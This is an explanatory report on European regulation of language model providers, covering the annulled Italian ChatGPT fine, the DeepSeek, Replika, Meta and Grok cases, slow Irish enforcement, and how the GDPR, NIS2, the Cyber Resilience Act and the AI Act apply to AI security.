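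The court also objected to the Garante's approach on practical grounds. Lawyers can often disagree about whether an infringement has ended, and a court would have to examine the infringement before it knew which authority was entitled to examine it. One case could also be divided between two authorities, as this one had been. The Garante had further argued that the rules in force at the time of the infringement should apply. The court answered that the rules had stayed the same and only the facts had changed. It added that other authorities with inquiries into OpenAI had passed their files to Ireland.

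The court has the stronger case on procedure because the opinion's passage on new establishments refers to every pending proceeding and makes no exception for completed infringements. The EDPB also chose the final decision as the cut-off because it is easy to identify, and a test based on the nature of each infringement would lose that advantage. For example, the Garante classified the transparency failures as complete on launch day, but treated them as having lasted four months when it set the fine.

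The EDPB's explanation of the word "mainly" gives the Garante a better argument. The EDPB wrote that, for a change of establishment to occur, the infringements "need to have been committed over a certain period of time". But if an infringement ended before the case began, the company can still move during the investigation, however brief the infringement was. The explanation therefore makes most sense if the EDPB was thinking of infringements that continued during the move. Its ChatGPT taskforce seems to have read the opinion the same way. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum, the taskforce referred specifically to continuing infringements when it said, in a footnote to its 2024 report, that authorities should transfer pending cases.

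### Conduct from before the Irish establishment

The judgment may have left nobody able to penalise what OpenAI did in its first months in Europe. *Establish, Then Escape?* (2026), by Christakis and the Italian data protection lawyer Giulio Monga, argues that the court took the case away from the Garante without showing how the DPC could take it over. A lead authority has power over a company because the company is established in its country. OpenAI was not established in Ireland when it launched ChatGPT, so the DPC may have no power over that period either.

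The GDPR's definition of cross-border processing supports them. The one-stop-shop applies only to such processing, and both versions of the definition in Article 4(23) require it to take place in the context of the activities of one or more EU establishments. OpenAI had no EU establishment in November 2022, so on a literal reading its use of data at that time was not cross-border processing, however many countries it affected. The Garante weakened its position by accepting that the processing was cross-border simply because it could affect people in several member states.

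The EDPB's opinion also contains an answer to Christakis and Monga. Under the opinion, the case passes from the first authority to the one in the new country, which becomes the lead, and "the proceeding will continue" there. The new authority can also use the evidence that the first one gathered. The court plainly expected the DPC to take over, but it is less certain that the DPC can, because an EDPB opinion cannot give an authority powers that the GDPR does not. Christakis and Monga suggest that the question may need to go to the EU's Court of Justice, which seems right.

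One of their criticisms, that the court erased the distinction between finished and continuing infringements "without examining it", goes too far. The court did examine the distinction and gave several reasons for rejecting it. But it did not discuss whether the DPC could punish infringements that had ended before OpenAI Ireland became the company's EU establishment.

The problem could affect other companies. Christakis and Monga give the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company with no EU establishment, which about a dozen European authorities were investigating separately. If DeepSeek opened a recognised office in one EU country a month before one of those authorities issued a fine, the court's reasoning would invalidate that fine and end all the other pending cases. That country's authority might then be unable to punish anything that ended before the office opened.

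Providers outside the EU would find this harder to copy than PPC Land suggests when it calls it a playbook for all of them. The EDPB requires a new establishment to be real and lasting, and tells authorities to check for artificial moves. A company would also have to complete the move before any authority reached a final decision. The move would protect it only in part, because the EDPB says a change of lead authority does not undo steps the first authority has already taken. An urgent order like the one issued in March 2023 could still force a company to change its product.

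There is little sign that OpenAI planned such an escape. It incorporated its Irish subsidiary six days before the Garante's first order and had been preparing to do so before the leak. The Garante also had time to issue a final decision, since OpenAI answered the regulator's last written questions on 20 November 2023, almost three months before the DPC recognised the Irish establishment. A decision in that period would have withstood this objection, although OpenAI could still have challenged it on the other nine grounds.

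### After the annulment

The judgment cancelled the fine and the order to run a six-month campaign. It did not affect the urgent order of March 2023 or the conditions set that April, which OpenAI had not asked the court to annul. It also did not clear OpenAI of the charges, because the court did not rule on them. Each side had to pay its own legal costs, partly because the questions were new.

The Garante said in March 2026 that it could not decide whether to appeal until it had seen the court's reasons, which became public on 28 May. In early June, PPC Land reported that an appeal to the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest court for such cases, was still possible. No appeal seems to have been reported since. The Garante says on its website that it has "temporarily removed" the decision because of the judgment.

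It is also unclear what the DPC has done with the Italian files. The Garante passed on only the matters it considered to be continuing, including the accuracy of ChatGPT's answers and the use of legitimate interests for training. These are the harder questions in the case, and they matter to every language model provider. The Garante kept the charges about the leak, the missing information and the age checks. To pursue those too, the DPC would first have to conclude that it has power over conduct from before OpenAI had an Irish establishment. By March 2026, two years after the DPC became the lead authority, no authority except the Garante had published a final decision on ChatGPT's launch period, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum.

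## Other actions by data protection authorities

Data protection authorities opened many other cases over language models between 2023 and 2026. Most ended in an agreement with the company or are still open. The Irish DPC handled several of the largest, because Meta, Google, X and, since February 2024, OpenAI have their main EU establishment in Ireland.

### The remaining ChatGPT investigations

In 2023 authorities in Spain, France, Poland and several German states opened their own investigations into ChatGPT. France's CNIL received at least five complaints. In Poland the security researcher Lukasz Olejnik complained that ChatGPT had made up details of his biography, as Christakis recounts in his article for the Cross-Border Data Forum. In April 2024 Noyb filed a complaint in Austria about ChatGPT's accuracy.

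Shortly after Italy announced its fine, a representative of another national authority told Christakis that its own decision on OpenAI was ready and should appear very soon. The decision had still not appeared by March 2026, most likely because the cases passed to Ireland once OpenAI had set up there. But that doesn't explain why none of these authorities reached a decision before February 2024.

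The Data Protection Commission (DPC) seems to have published no decision on OpenAI either. Its *Fines* page, last updated in April 2026, does not list the company. The DPC's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) names three inquiries that it announced in 2025, none of which concerns OpenAI. The DPC may still be working on the files, because it can examine a complaint without announcing a large inquiry.

### Replika

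Replika, a companion app from the American company Luka, lets users chat with an artificial character that can play a friend or a romantic partner. The Garante ordered Luka to stop processing Italian users' data in February 2023, almost two months before its order against ChatGPT. The regulator was worried about children and emotionally fragile adults, and the app had no working age check.

In April 2025 the Garante fined Luka €5 million. It found that Luka had not, as of February 2023, identified a legal ground for using personal data, and that its privacy policy was inadequate. Luka had also failed to check users' ages, although it said the service excluded minors. The Garante opened a separate inquiry into how the company trained the model behind its app.

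The fine against Luka, the company behind Replika, concerned infringements from the same winter as the ChatGPT fine. Christakis called the ChatGPT fine Europe's only final GDPR action over the months when generative AI first became publicly available, a claim that often appears in accounts of the case. Read literally, this overlooks Replika, but later in the article he refers more precisely to violations linked to ChatGPT's own launch, between November 2022 and March 2023. He is right on that narrower definition, because Replika had been on the market since 2017.

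It is unclear whether Luka paid or appealed the €5 million fine that the Garante imposed, so it is too early to say that the fine has survived in court. The objection that undid the ChatGPT fine would help Luka only if the company had set up in another EU country before the Garante decided the case.

### DeepSeek

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, and within days its app had overtaken ChatGPT at the top of Apple's American app store. DeepSeek's privacy policy stated that the company stored users' data in China. *DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026) traces what regulators did next.

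On 28 January the Garante asked the two companies behind the service what personal data they collected, where they got it, what legal ground they relied on and whether they kept it on Chinese servers. The companies replied the next day that they had not entered the Italian market and did not plan to. They said they had removed the app from Italian app stores and that the GDPR did not apply to them. The Garante found that people in Italy could still use the website and that those already registered could still use the service. On 30 January it banned the companies from processing Italian users' data and opened an investigation.

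The Garante objected that DeepSeek's privacy policy was available only in English and did not give a legal ground for each use of data. It also held that storing the data in China breached the GDPR's safeguards, in particular Article 32 on security. Security played a larger part here than in the ChatGPT fine, but only as the protection of users' data. Other public bodies warned about DeepSeek on cybersecurity and national security grounds.

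DeepSeek changed some of what the Garante had criticised. Its new privacy policy of 14 February 2025 had a section for European users, and the current version gives a legal ground for each purpose of data processing and lists people's rights. In late May the company named a representative in the EU, as the GDPR requires of companies that serve people there without having an establishment in the EU. The Italian ban was still in force in March 2026 despite these changes.

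Christakis and Raj list investigations in a dozen other European countries, but the steps behind that number vary a good deal:

- The German authorities began a coordinated investigation, and the Greek authority opened one after the civil society group Homo Digitalis asked for it.
- The Irish and Croatian authorities sent DeepSeek questions, and France's CNIL said that it would.
- The Polish and Dutch authorities announced that they were examining the service.
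- In Belgium, Spain and Portugal, consumer organisations filed complaints.
- The authorities in Luxembourg and Lithuania published warnings to users.

The Irish authority has not said publicly what followed its questions. On 12 February 2025 the EDPB expanded its ChatGPT taskforce to cover AI enforcement and said a "quick response team" was needed. Coordination matters more in cases like DeepSeek's, where the one-stop-shop does not apply.

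On 6 May 2025 the Berlin authority asked DeepSeek to stop offering its apps in Germany, stop sending data to China or make the transfers lawful. DeepSeek did not comply. On 27 June the authority reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under Article 16 of the Digital Services Act, which requires platforms to let people report such content and to consider their reports. Three other German state authorities supported this step, but the reports were not binding, and both companies kept the app in their German stores.

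The Berlin authority's legal argument was also open to challenge. It relied mainly on the GDPR's rules for transferring personal data to countries outside the EU. Under the EDPB's guidelines, those rules do not cover a foreign company that collects data directly from users in the EU, as DeepSeek does when someone in Berlin types a question into its chatbot. Christakis and Raj think the authority chose the wrong provision and had better ones available, such as the duties on transparency and security. They also worry about asking Apple and Google to settle a difficult GDPR dispute. Their concern is fair, because the platforms would be deciding on a breach that no authority or court had yet established.

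South Korea's privacy regulator obtained more from the same company in less time. It found that DeepSeek had sent users' prompts to other companies, including ByteDance, without telling them. DeepSeek withdrew the app from Korean stores in February 2025 at the regulator's request, appointed a local representative and blocked the transfers in April. It then accepted a list of corrections, and downloads resumed on 28 April, about ten weeks after they had stopped. Christakis and Raj attribute the difference partly to the Korean regulator's reputation for tough enforcement and partly to how much DeepSeek wanted each market.

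They also credit regulators with keeping DeepSeek's market share in the West low while its worldwide downloads rose by 960% in nine months. This is plausible for Italy but harder to show for Germany, where the app stayed in the stores. Many governments had also told their staff not to use it.

### Meta's use of public posts

In 2024 Meta planned to train its language models on public Facebook and Instagram posts by adults in Europe. It agreed to pause the plan in June, after what Christakis describes as intensive engagement with the DPC, which had not imposed a ban or a fine. The DPC used the pause to ask the EDPB for an opinion on AI models. The opinion appeared that December and now applies to other companies as well as Meta.

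Meta resumed the training in May 2025. By then it had rewritten its notices to users and made it easier for them to object. It also removed identifying details from the training data and filtered the model's answers. Christakis writes that these conditions "bore little resemblance to its original proposal".

The DPC's success seems limited. Despite new safeguards, Meta kept the central part of its plan. It still trained on adults' public posts without asking for consent, and people who disliked this still had to object. The DPC gained a delay of nearly a year and a better position for people who knew about the training and wanted to opt out.

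The DPC allowed the training to go ahead without ruling that it was lawful. A German consumer organisation asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne to stop Meta before the training resumed. The court refused on 23 May 2025, taking the preliminary view that Meta could rely on legitimate interests. Because the ruling came in urgent proceedings, it did not settle the matter, but few other outcomes in this area have had even this much support from a court.

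### Grok and PaLM 2

X, formerly Twitter, was less willing to wait, and in 2024 it used its European users' public posts to train Grok, a chatbot from xAI, another of Elon Musk's companies. That August the DPC asked the Irish High Court for an urgent order to stop this use of the posts. According to Christakis, no lead authority had used such powers over AI before.

Before the court ruled, X undertook not to use the posts it had processed for training between 7 May and 1 August 2024. In September it made the undertaking permanent, and the proceedings ended. Accounts that describe X as having permanently stopped the training overstate the result, because the undertaking covered only posts processed during those roughly three months.

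The court action secured a quick result but did not settle whether X had a legal ground for training generative AI on European users' data. The DPC had to start again on that question, and in April 2025 it opened a formal inquiry into the training.

The Data Protection Commission (2026) opened a second inquiry into X in February 2026, after users had apparently prompted Grok to create sexualised images of real people, including children. It said it had been in contact with the company since the first media reports some weeks earlier. The inquiry is examining whether X had a lawful basis for using the personal data in the images, built data protection into the product, and assessed the risks beforehand. The European Commission had already opened its own case over Grok under the Digital Services Act.

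The inquiry into Google, which is older and narrower, began on 12 September 2024 (Fortune, 2024) and concerns PaLM 2, a language model that Google released in 2023. The DPC is examining whether Google had to carry out a data protection impact assessment before it used Europeans' personal data to develop the model and, if so, whether it did (Ní Aodha, *Data Protection Commission launches probe into Google's AI model*). A company must complete such an assessment, a written study of the risks to people, before it uses personal data in a way likely to put their rights at high risk.

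By the time the inquiry opened, Google had moved its chatbot to Gemini, a newer family of models. More than two years later, the DPC seems not to have announced a decision. It did fine Google €403 million on 21 September 2026, but that was for the company's use of location data (Data Protection Commission, 2026).

Irish inquiries often take this long. In one case from the DPC's annual report, somebody asked Meta in 2018 for a copy of their personal data and complained when the company refused part of the request. The DPC issued a preliminary draft decision in October 2025, and Meta went to court in December to challenge it. At that pace, a company could release several new generations of a language model before an inquiry into it ended.

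### The outcomes so far

The table includes the Italian ChatGPT case for completeness.

| Outcome | Case | Measure | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | ChatGPT, Italy | €15 million, November 2024 | Annulled in March 2026 |
| Fine | Replika, Italy | €5 million, April 2025 | Unclear whether Luka appealed or paid |
| Ban | Replika, Italy | Urgent order, February 2023 | Followed by the fine |
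| Ban | ChatGPT, Italy | Urgent order, March 2023 | Suspended the next month, on conditions |
| Ban | DeepSeek, Italy | Urgent order, January 2025 | In force in March 2026 |
| Negotiated change | Meta, Ireland | Pause in training, June 2024 | Training resumed in May 2025 with more safeguards |
| Negotiated change | Grok, Ireland | Undertaking on posts from May to August 2024 | Permanent since September 2024 |
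| Open inquiry | PaLM 2, Ireland | Inquiry since September 2024 | No decision announced |
| Open inquiry | Grok training, Ireland | Inquiry since April 2025 | No decision announced |
| Open inquiry | Grok images, Ireland | Inquiry since February 2026 | No decision announced |
| Open inquiry | DeepSeek, Germany and Greece | Investigations since February 2025 | No decision announced |
| Unresolved | ChatGPT, other EU countries | Investigations since 2023 | No decision on the launch period by March 2026 |

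Two authorities account for nearly all the results. The Garante issued every ban and both fines, and the DPC negotiated both changes. Most other authorities asked questions, received complaints or issued warnings, so it is a little misleading to say that Europe's privacy regulators moved together. The early response was fast in large part because the Italian authority was willing to issue an urgent order within days.

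### The Irish review of AI supervision

Much of the DPC's work never appears in a list of cases. Its supervision staff talk to companies about products, often before launch, and suggest changes. In September 2026 the Data Protection Commission published a review of this work, *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation*. It describes supervision as voluntary and compares it to a regulatory sandbox, where companies can develop a product under a regulator's oversight.

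Between 2021 and 2025 the DPC dealt with companies on about 180 AI products and services. The companies included Apple, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, TikTok and X (Data Protection Commission, 2026). Only some of the products were language models, and others estimated people's ages, recognised faces or recommended videos.

The DPC reports a "significant increase" in this work and attributes it partly to generative AI. Deputy commissioner Cathal Ryan told a conference that by May 2026 AI accounted for a quarter of all the authority's contact with companies, and generative AI for 79% of that share, according to the Linkomies article *Ireland DPC prioritises AI and prepares to issue a report on its approach*. Generative AI therefore accounted for roughly a fifth of all contact.

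The DPC often approaches companies for voluntary engagement instead of waiting for them to call. In 2025 it conducted 1,222 supervision engagements of all kinds, 498 of them with multinational technology companies, and it started 57% of those itself, according to the law firm Arthur Cox. Its staff grew to match the work, from 210 in January 2024 to 251 that December (Data Protection Commission, 2025), and to 295 by the end of 2025.

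Transparency problems came up in 72% of decisions by the Irish DPC's supervision team, according to Woollacott (2026) in *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements*. These decisions were probably recommendations, since the DPC's own charts count recommendations and supervision doesn't normally end in a formal ruling. The other main concern was how companies relied on legitimate interests to justify AI training.

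Some companies thought they had good reason to say little. If a company explains how its AI detects fraud, for example, criminals may learn to evade it. The DPC recognised the problem but told companies that informing people after using their data does not remove the duty to inform them beforehand. A privacy authority will not necessarily accept security as a reason for silence.

The review says little about security and does not treat it as one of the main lessons of the DPC's five years of work. The chapter on AI technologies has sections on transparency, legal basis, the right to object, data minimisation, children and automated decisions, but none on security. Security is also not among the four areas in which the DPC says it secured significant improvements (legal basis, transparency, data minimisation and the protection of children). The DPC did read companies' descriptions of their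 "technical and organisational measures", a GDPR phrase that covers security among other things, so it may well have raised the subject in individual cases.

Outsiders can't easily judge how much this supervision achieved, because the Data Protection Commission (DPC) is describing its own success and the documents that would show a product before and after its advice are mostly confidential. Its more specific claims are easier to assess. On 4 December 2026, the DPC announced in its *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026) that several companies had dropped plans to train models on users' private messages. It didn't name the companies, but it was clear about what they had planned and what changed. The DPC has also said publicly that such training breaches the GDPR, so anyone who later finds a company doing it can cite the regulator's position.

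### Irish fines imposed and paid

If negotiation fails, the DPC can impose a fine, and on paper it has been the most feared privacy authority in Europe. It has imposed about €4.5 billion in fines but has so far collected barely €20 million, less than half a percent, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026).

Irish law explains most of the gap. A fine becomes payable only when a court confirms it. If the company does not appeal, the DPC has to ask the Circuit Court to confirm the fine, and the company then has 28 days to pay. If the company appeals, the DPC cannot collect the fine until the appeal is over. The money goes to the Irish state, so the DPC does not lose money because of the delay.

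Large companies almost always appeal. In April 2026 the DPC's list contained twelve fines of more than €1 million, and eleven of them were under appeal. WhatsApp has been contesting a €225 million fine since 2021. The only fine above €1 million not under appeal was a €17 million fine on Meta from March 2022, which makes up about 85% of the money the DPC has collected. The other fines the DPC had collected were all below €1 million, and just over half of them were against Irish public bodies such as the health service, universities and councils.

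None of the listed fines concerns the training of a language model, but the figures matter for the open inquiries into Google and X, because a fine in either case would probably also go unpaid while the courts review it. The courts may still confirm the billions in unpaid fines. But a provider deciding today whether to change a product has little reason to fear a payment that is likely to be years away, and more reason to fear an order that delays a launch.

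### Whether guidance has outrun enforcement

Christakis argues that authorities have issued extensive guidance on scraping and AI training while formal enforcement has almost disappeared. He considers Italy's ban on DeepSeek the notable exception. He also notes that a Luxembourg court annulled Amazon's €746 million GDPR fine over targeted advertising in the same week as the ChatGPT ruling. The court largely agreed that Amazon had broken the rules but found that the authority had not properly assessed fault and proportionality. Christakis wonders whether the political mood against regulation has influenced the authorities.

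The same article contains most of the evidence against a gloomy reading. OpenAI changed ChatGPT within weeks of the Italian order, Meta delayed its training for almost a year, and X gave up a set of training data. None of these changes involved a fine. Christakis accepts this but objects mainly that such results improve particular practices without clarifying for the rest of the industry what the law requires.

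His examples of Meta and X are convincing because each company had a known plan and changed it after the regulator stepped in. But he goes too far in saying that, without pressure from regulators, OpenAI and others would not have set up in Europe, appointed data protection officers or published European privacy policies. OpenAI had commercial reasons to open an office in Dublin, and the move also eased regulatory pressure on it elsewhere.

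His argument about precedent is stronger. When Meta and the DPC agree on a set of safeguards, a smaller company cannot tell which were essential or whether fewer would have been enough. The EDPB's opinion helps only a little, because it leaves the balancing test to individual cases, which tend to end in a private understanding or an unfinished inquiry. A published decision with reasons would help competitors even if the fine went unpaid for years.

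The lack of decisions also weakens the authorities' position. Their leverage depends on the belief that they could ban the training of a model on personal data or order its deletion, and no court has yet reviewed such an order against a major provider on its merits. The inquiries into PaLM 2 and Grok could lead to the first such review. Until then, a provider that refuses to cooperate can reasonably hope that the DPC would rather negotiate than test its powers in court.

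## What security law covered before August 2026 and how it was used

Privacy authorities were often slow, but the GDPR gave them clear power over most language model providers. Security authorities had laws that mostly did not apply yet or were poorly suited to chatbots.

Suppose an American company with 300 employees and no office in the EU sells a chatbot to Europeans from servers in the United States. Consumers use it through a website and a phone app, and businesses connect their own software to the model through an application programming interface (API). In June 2026 an intruder copies thousands of customers' conversations.

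| Law | Who has duties | From when | Who enforces it | Highest fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 32 to 34 | Anyone who uses personal data, and companies that handle it for them | May 2018 | Data protection authorities | €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover |
| NIS2 | Medium-sized and large organisations in listed sectors | 18 October 2024, through national laws | National cybersecurity authorities | At least €10 million or 2% for essential entities, and at least €7 million or 1.4% for important ones |
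| Cyber Resilience Act | Mainly manufacturers of connected hardware and software | 11 September 2026 for reporting, 11 December 2027 for most other duties | National market surveillance authorities | €15 million or 2.5% |
| Cybersecurity Act | Companies that choose to certify a product or service | June 2019 | National certification authorities | Set by each member state |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | AI Office or national market surveillance authorities | €15 million or 3% |

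Only the GDPR would clearly have applied to this break-in, though NIS2 might have as well. No authority could have used the other three laws against the company that month.

### The GDPR's security and breach duties

Article 32 requires a company to protect personal data with measures that suit the risk, taking account of the available technology and the cost. It mentions encryption, the ability to restore data after an incident and regular testing. In December 2023, in a case about a hacked Bulgarian tax agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that a break-in does not by itself prove that the security was inadequate. But in a claim for damages, the organisation that held the data has to show that its measures were appropriate.

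Under Article 33, the company would have to report the break-in within 72 hours of learning about it, unless it was unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. Because the company has no EU establishment, it has no lead authority to which it could send a single report. Under EDPB guidance from March 2023, it should notify the authority in every member state where affected people live, which for a popular chatbot could mean more than twenty reports. Article 34 also requires the company to tell those people if the risk to them is high. Conversations about illness or debt would probably meet that test, unless the company had encrypted them so that the intruder could not read them.

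A breach of these three articles falls under the lower of the GDPR's two ceilings for fines. An authority can still apply the higher ceiling by relying on Article 5's general principle of integrity and confidentiality.

These duties protect only personal data. If the intruder had copied just the model's weights, the duties would have applied only if the weights contained personal data, a question on which Hamburg and the EDPB disagreed. In the EDPB's view, the theft of a model that is not anonymous could itself be a breach that the provider must report.

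### Whether a model service is a cloud service under NIS2

NIS2, formally *Directive (EU) 2022/2555* (2022), generally imposes duties on companies that belong to a listed type, are at least medium-sized and provide services in the European Union. The company in the example is large enough, but the list has no entry for AI models, so its duties depend largely on whether it provides a "cloud computing service".

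The definition requires that customers can reach the service over a network from ordinary devices, that many of them share the same equipment, and that the provider can add and release computing power as demand changes. A chatbot plainly meets these conditions. The definition also requires "on-demand administration", which is harder to apply.

Recital 33 of the directive, on EUR-Lex, describes on-demand administration as a customer's ability to obtain computing capabilities, such as server time or storage, without any human involvement by the provider. A business that uses the API comes close to this, because it can open an account, choose a model and buy capacity without speaking to anyone. A person who asks the chatbot for a recipe does not administer anything in the ordinary sense.

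The recital also counts software as a service as cloud computing, and includes applications among the resources a cloud provider can offer. Hosted email and office programs fit that description, and a subscription chatbot resembles them, which is a good argument for covering the consumer product too. But if every program on a remote server were a cloud service, the directive would have little need for separate categories for online marketplaces, search engines and social networks.

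The API is probably a cloud service, but it is doubtful whether the consumer chatbot is one on its own. That doubt may matter less for a company that sells both, because NIS2 applies to organisations, and Article 21 requires them to manage the risks to the systems they use for their operations or services. If the API brings the company under NIS2, the company must also manage the risks to the systems behind the chatbot. Providers that already run a large cloud business, such as Google, have an even weaker case that NIS2 does not apply to them.

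If the company were a cloud provider, its 300 employees would make it an "essential" entity under NIS2. Authorities could inspect it without first suspecting a breach, whereas they can examine a smaller, "important" entity only after receiving some indication of a problem. Because the company is based outside the EU, it would also have to appoint a representative in a member state where it offers the service, and that country would have jurisdiction. If it appointed nobody, any member state where it provides the service could take legal action against it.

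Cloud providers also have to register with their national authority, which forwards most of the details to ENISA. The directive gives authorities access to ENISA's registry but does not require public access, so outsiders cannot easily check which language model providers consider themselves covered.

When a break-in exposes users' conversations, NIS2 gives privacy authorities priority over cybersecurity authorities in issuing fines. Article 35 requires a cybersecurity authority to inform its data protection counterpart if a security failure could involve a reportable breach of personal data. Once the data protection authority has fined the company, the cybersecurity authority cannot fine it for the same conduct, though it can still issue warnings and binding orders.

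Timing was also a problem. NIS2 is a directive, so a national authority can enforce it against a company only through national law, and the deadline for those laws came 19 months after the ChatGPT leak. A 2016 directive had already covered cloud services, but with lighter supervision. In July 2026, 21 months after the deadline, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president responsible for technology and security, still stressed "the urgency of implementing especially the NIS2 directive" (*Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*).

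### Connected products and certificates

The Cyber Resilience Act covers the company's phone app because the app is a software product. The servers that process the app's requests count as part of that product, because the company designed the software that runs on them and the app cannot work without it. The Act calls this "remote data processing". A website that does not support such a product falls outside the Act. According to the Act's preamble, cloud services of that kind fall under NIS2.

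The Act can therefore cover a model as part of an app but not when someone uses the same model, on the same servers, through a browser. A provider is unlikely to secure the two services separately. The distinction matters more for a company that offers only a website or an API, because it could fall outside the Act altogether.

None of the Cyber Resilience Act's duties on manufacturers applied before August 2026. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities attackers are actively exploiting and severe incidents that affect a product's security, including for products already on the market. The requirements to design products securely and fix vulnerabilities during their supported life start on 11 December 2027. A market surveillance authority will then be able to examine the security of a chatbot app even if nobody has stolen personal data.

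The Cybersecurity Act, adopted in 2019, is older but gives authorities much less to enforce. It gave ENISA a permanent mandate and created a system of European security certificates, which are voluntary unless another law requires them. The first scheme, adopted by the Commission in January 2024, covers products such as chips and smart cards, not hosted chatbots. A company that never applied for a certificate would have broken no rule, and authorities would have had no certificate to withdraw.

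### Article 15 of the AI Act and the delay of the high-risk rules

Article 15 of the AI Act deals most directly with the weaknesses of AI systems themselves. It requires high-risk systems to withstand attempts by outsiders to change their behaviour or performance, for example by tampering with the training data or designing inputs that cause mistakes. The Act applies to anyone who places an AI system on the EU market, including companies based outside the EU (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

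A general chatbot is usually not a high-risk system, though. Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on what it is for, and the category includes tools for screening job applicants, assessing people's credit and marking exams. If a recruitment firm turned the American company's chatbot into a screening tool, the firm could become the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25. Article 15 would then apply to the firm, which may know far less about the model's weaknesses than the company that built it.

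These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The AI part of the Digital Omnibus, known as the AI Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for systems that are part of regulated products, such as medical devices. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amendments entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original date.

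The preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the AI Omnibus, gives two main reasons for the delay. The technical standards and guidance on how to comply were late, and so were the national authorities that would supervise companies. Lawmakers concluded that keeping the original date would raise companies' costs too much.

A provider that lawfully puts a system on the market before the new date can keep supplying the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. Language model products change often, so many may lose this exemption fairly soon, but providers will at first judge for themselves whether an update is significant.

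The delay cannot explain the lack of security enforcement before August 2026, because Article 15 was not due to apply until then. It did deprive national authorities of a power they would have gained that month. The timetable for the separate cybersecurity duty for the most capable general-purpose models did not change.

### Why governments decide on espionage risks

Security concerns about AI companies often have little to do with whether a product meets a technical standard. For example, a government may worry that a foreign state can read what its officials type into a chatbot. Under Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, "national security remains the sole responsibility of each Member State", and NIS2 also leaves national security to the member states.

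Neither the Commission nor ENISA can therefore ban a chatbot from government offices across the EU as an espionage risk. Each government decides for itself, often using intelligence it does not share. But the Court of Justice has held that a government cannot escape EU law merely by invoking national security, so a country that banned a foreign chatbot for everyone might still have to defend the ban in court. Rules for a government's own staff and devices are much easier to justify, and European governments mostly chose such rules when DeepSeek arrived.

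### Warnings and device bans over DeepSeek

NÚKIB, the Czech cybersecurity agency, gave unusually detailed reasons for acting against DeepSeek. Its *Warning Regarding Certain Products of the Company DeepSeek* (2025) applies to DeepSeek's apps, websites and API on devices that connect to critical infrastructure and other important information systems. Operators of those systems must treat the threat as high in their risk assessments. The warning is dated 9 July, but in its announcement NÚKIB (2025) gives the date of issue as 10 July and says the warning took effect once it was posted on the agency's official notice board.

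The agency relied partly on Chinese law. A 2017 law requires companies to support the state's intelligence work, and rules from 2021 require technology manufacturers to report security flaws to a ministry within two days of finding them. The agency also pointed to a long-running Chinese espionage campaign against the Czech foreign ministry. The agency's sources included classified information, which outsiders cannot check.

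NÚKIB also gave technical reasons for its warning. It found that DeepSeek's app collected detailed information about users' devices, sent some of it without encryption and protected the rest with outdated methods. A data protection authority might make similar findings under Article 32 of the GDPR. The legal consequence is different because NÚKIB told Czech organisations how to assess the product and did not order DeepSeek to fix it.

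The Czech government went further and banned DeepSeek's products from the state administration. KSAT's *The Czech Republic bans DeepSeek in state administration over cybersecurity concerns* (2025) quotes officials as saying the decision followed the agency's warning. NÚKIB used a Czech law from 2014. Neither step depended on NIS2, since the Czech act that implements it only took effect that November.

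Other European governments reached similar decisions, which Christakis and Raj list:

- Belgium told federal employees to uninstall DeepSeek from their work devices, after a risk assessment by the national cybersecurity centre.
- The Netherlands banned civil servants from using it on government devices because of the risk of espionage.
- The Danish Parliament banned it on the devices it issues.
- Britain's National Cyber Security Centre called its use a personal choice but warned that users' data would go to China and fall under Chinese law. The Department for Work and Pensions prohibited its staff from using it.

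The bans protected government data and may have discouraged some private use. They did not require DeepSeek to change anything, and private users in Czechia and Belgium could still use the app. In Europe, a privacy authority, Italy's Garante, issued a binding order to the company itself.

NÚKIB counted ten countries and territories that had acted against DeepSeek by April 2025 over national security or data protection. It singled out Italy and South Korea because DeepSeek's products had disappeared from app stores there. In both countries, the products disappeared after a privacy regulator intervened, so the security agency was citing privacy regulators' work in its own case.

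The Czech warning exempts DeepSeek's open models if an organisation runs them on its own equipment and they cannot contact DeepSeek's servers. This exemption makes sense if the main danger is that data will reach China, but less so if the model itself might be unsafe, for instance because it writes insecure code. Luxembourg's data protection authority was more cautious than the Czech security agency, and advised people not to install the model files on their computer systems at all.

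NÚKIB later issued a broader warning about technology that sends data to China or can be controlled from there. It stressed that the warning was not a direct ban. Organisations covered by Czech cybersecurity law had to consider the threat and take suitable precautions, but each could decide which ones to take.

### Technical advice and access to Mythos

Much of cybersecurity agencies' other work was advice. In October 2024, Germany's BSI and France's ANSSI jointly published recommendations on AI programming assistants, warning among other things that the assistants can leak confidential code and suggest insecure code. In August 2025 they set out design principles for systems built on language models. Such guidance helps organisations that use language models and may lead providers to improve their products, but it does not bind providers.

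ENISA was in a similar position with Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office work on AI safety* that Anthropic offered the agency access to its Mythos model. News about Mythos had led a member of the European Parliament to ask whether the EU had enough technical expertise to enforce its rules on advanced models. Virkkunen answered that most of the AI Office's safety staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, and that ENISA also supported the Commission.

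An offer of access is useful, but the company still decides who may test the model and on what terms. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had no legal power to demand access. In the same answer, Virkkunen said that from August 2026 companies would have to comply with requests for information and, where necessary, for access to models. The Commission's AI Office holds that power, so ENISA still has to rely on cooperation.

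### The July 2026 action plan

The European Commission presented its response to the new models on 7 July 2026, less than four weeks before it gained enforcement powers. Its *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) contains nine key actions and argues that AI helps attackers find and exploit software flaws faster, and that defenders have to speed up as well.

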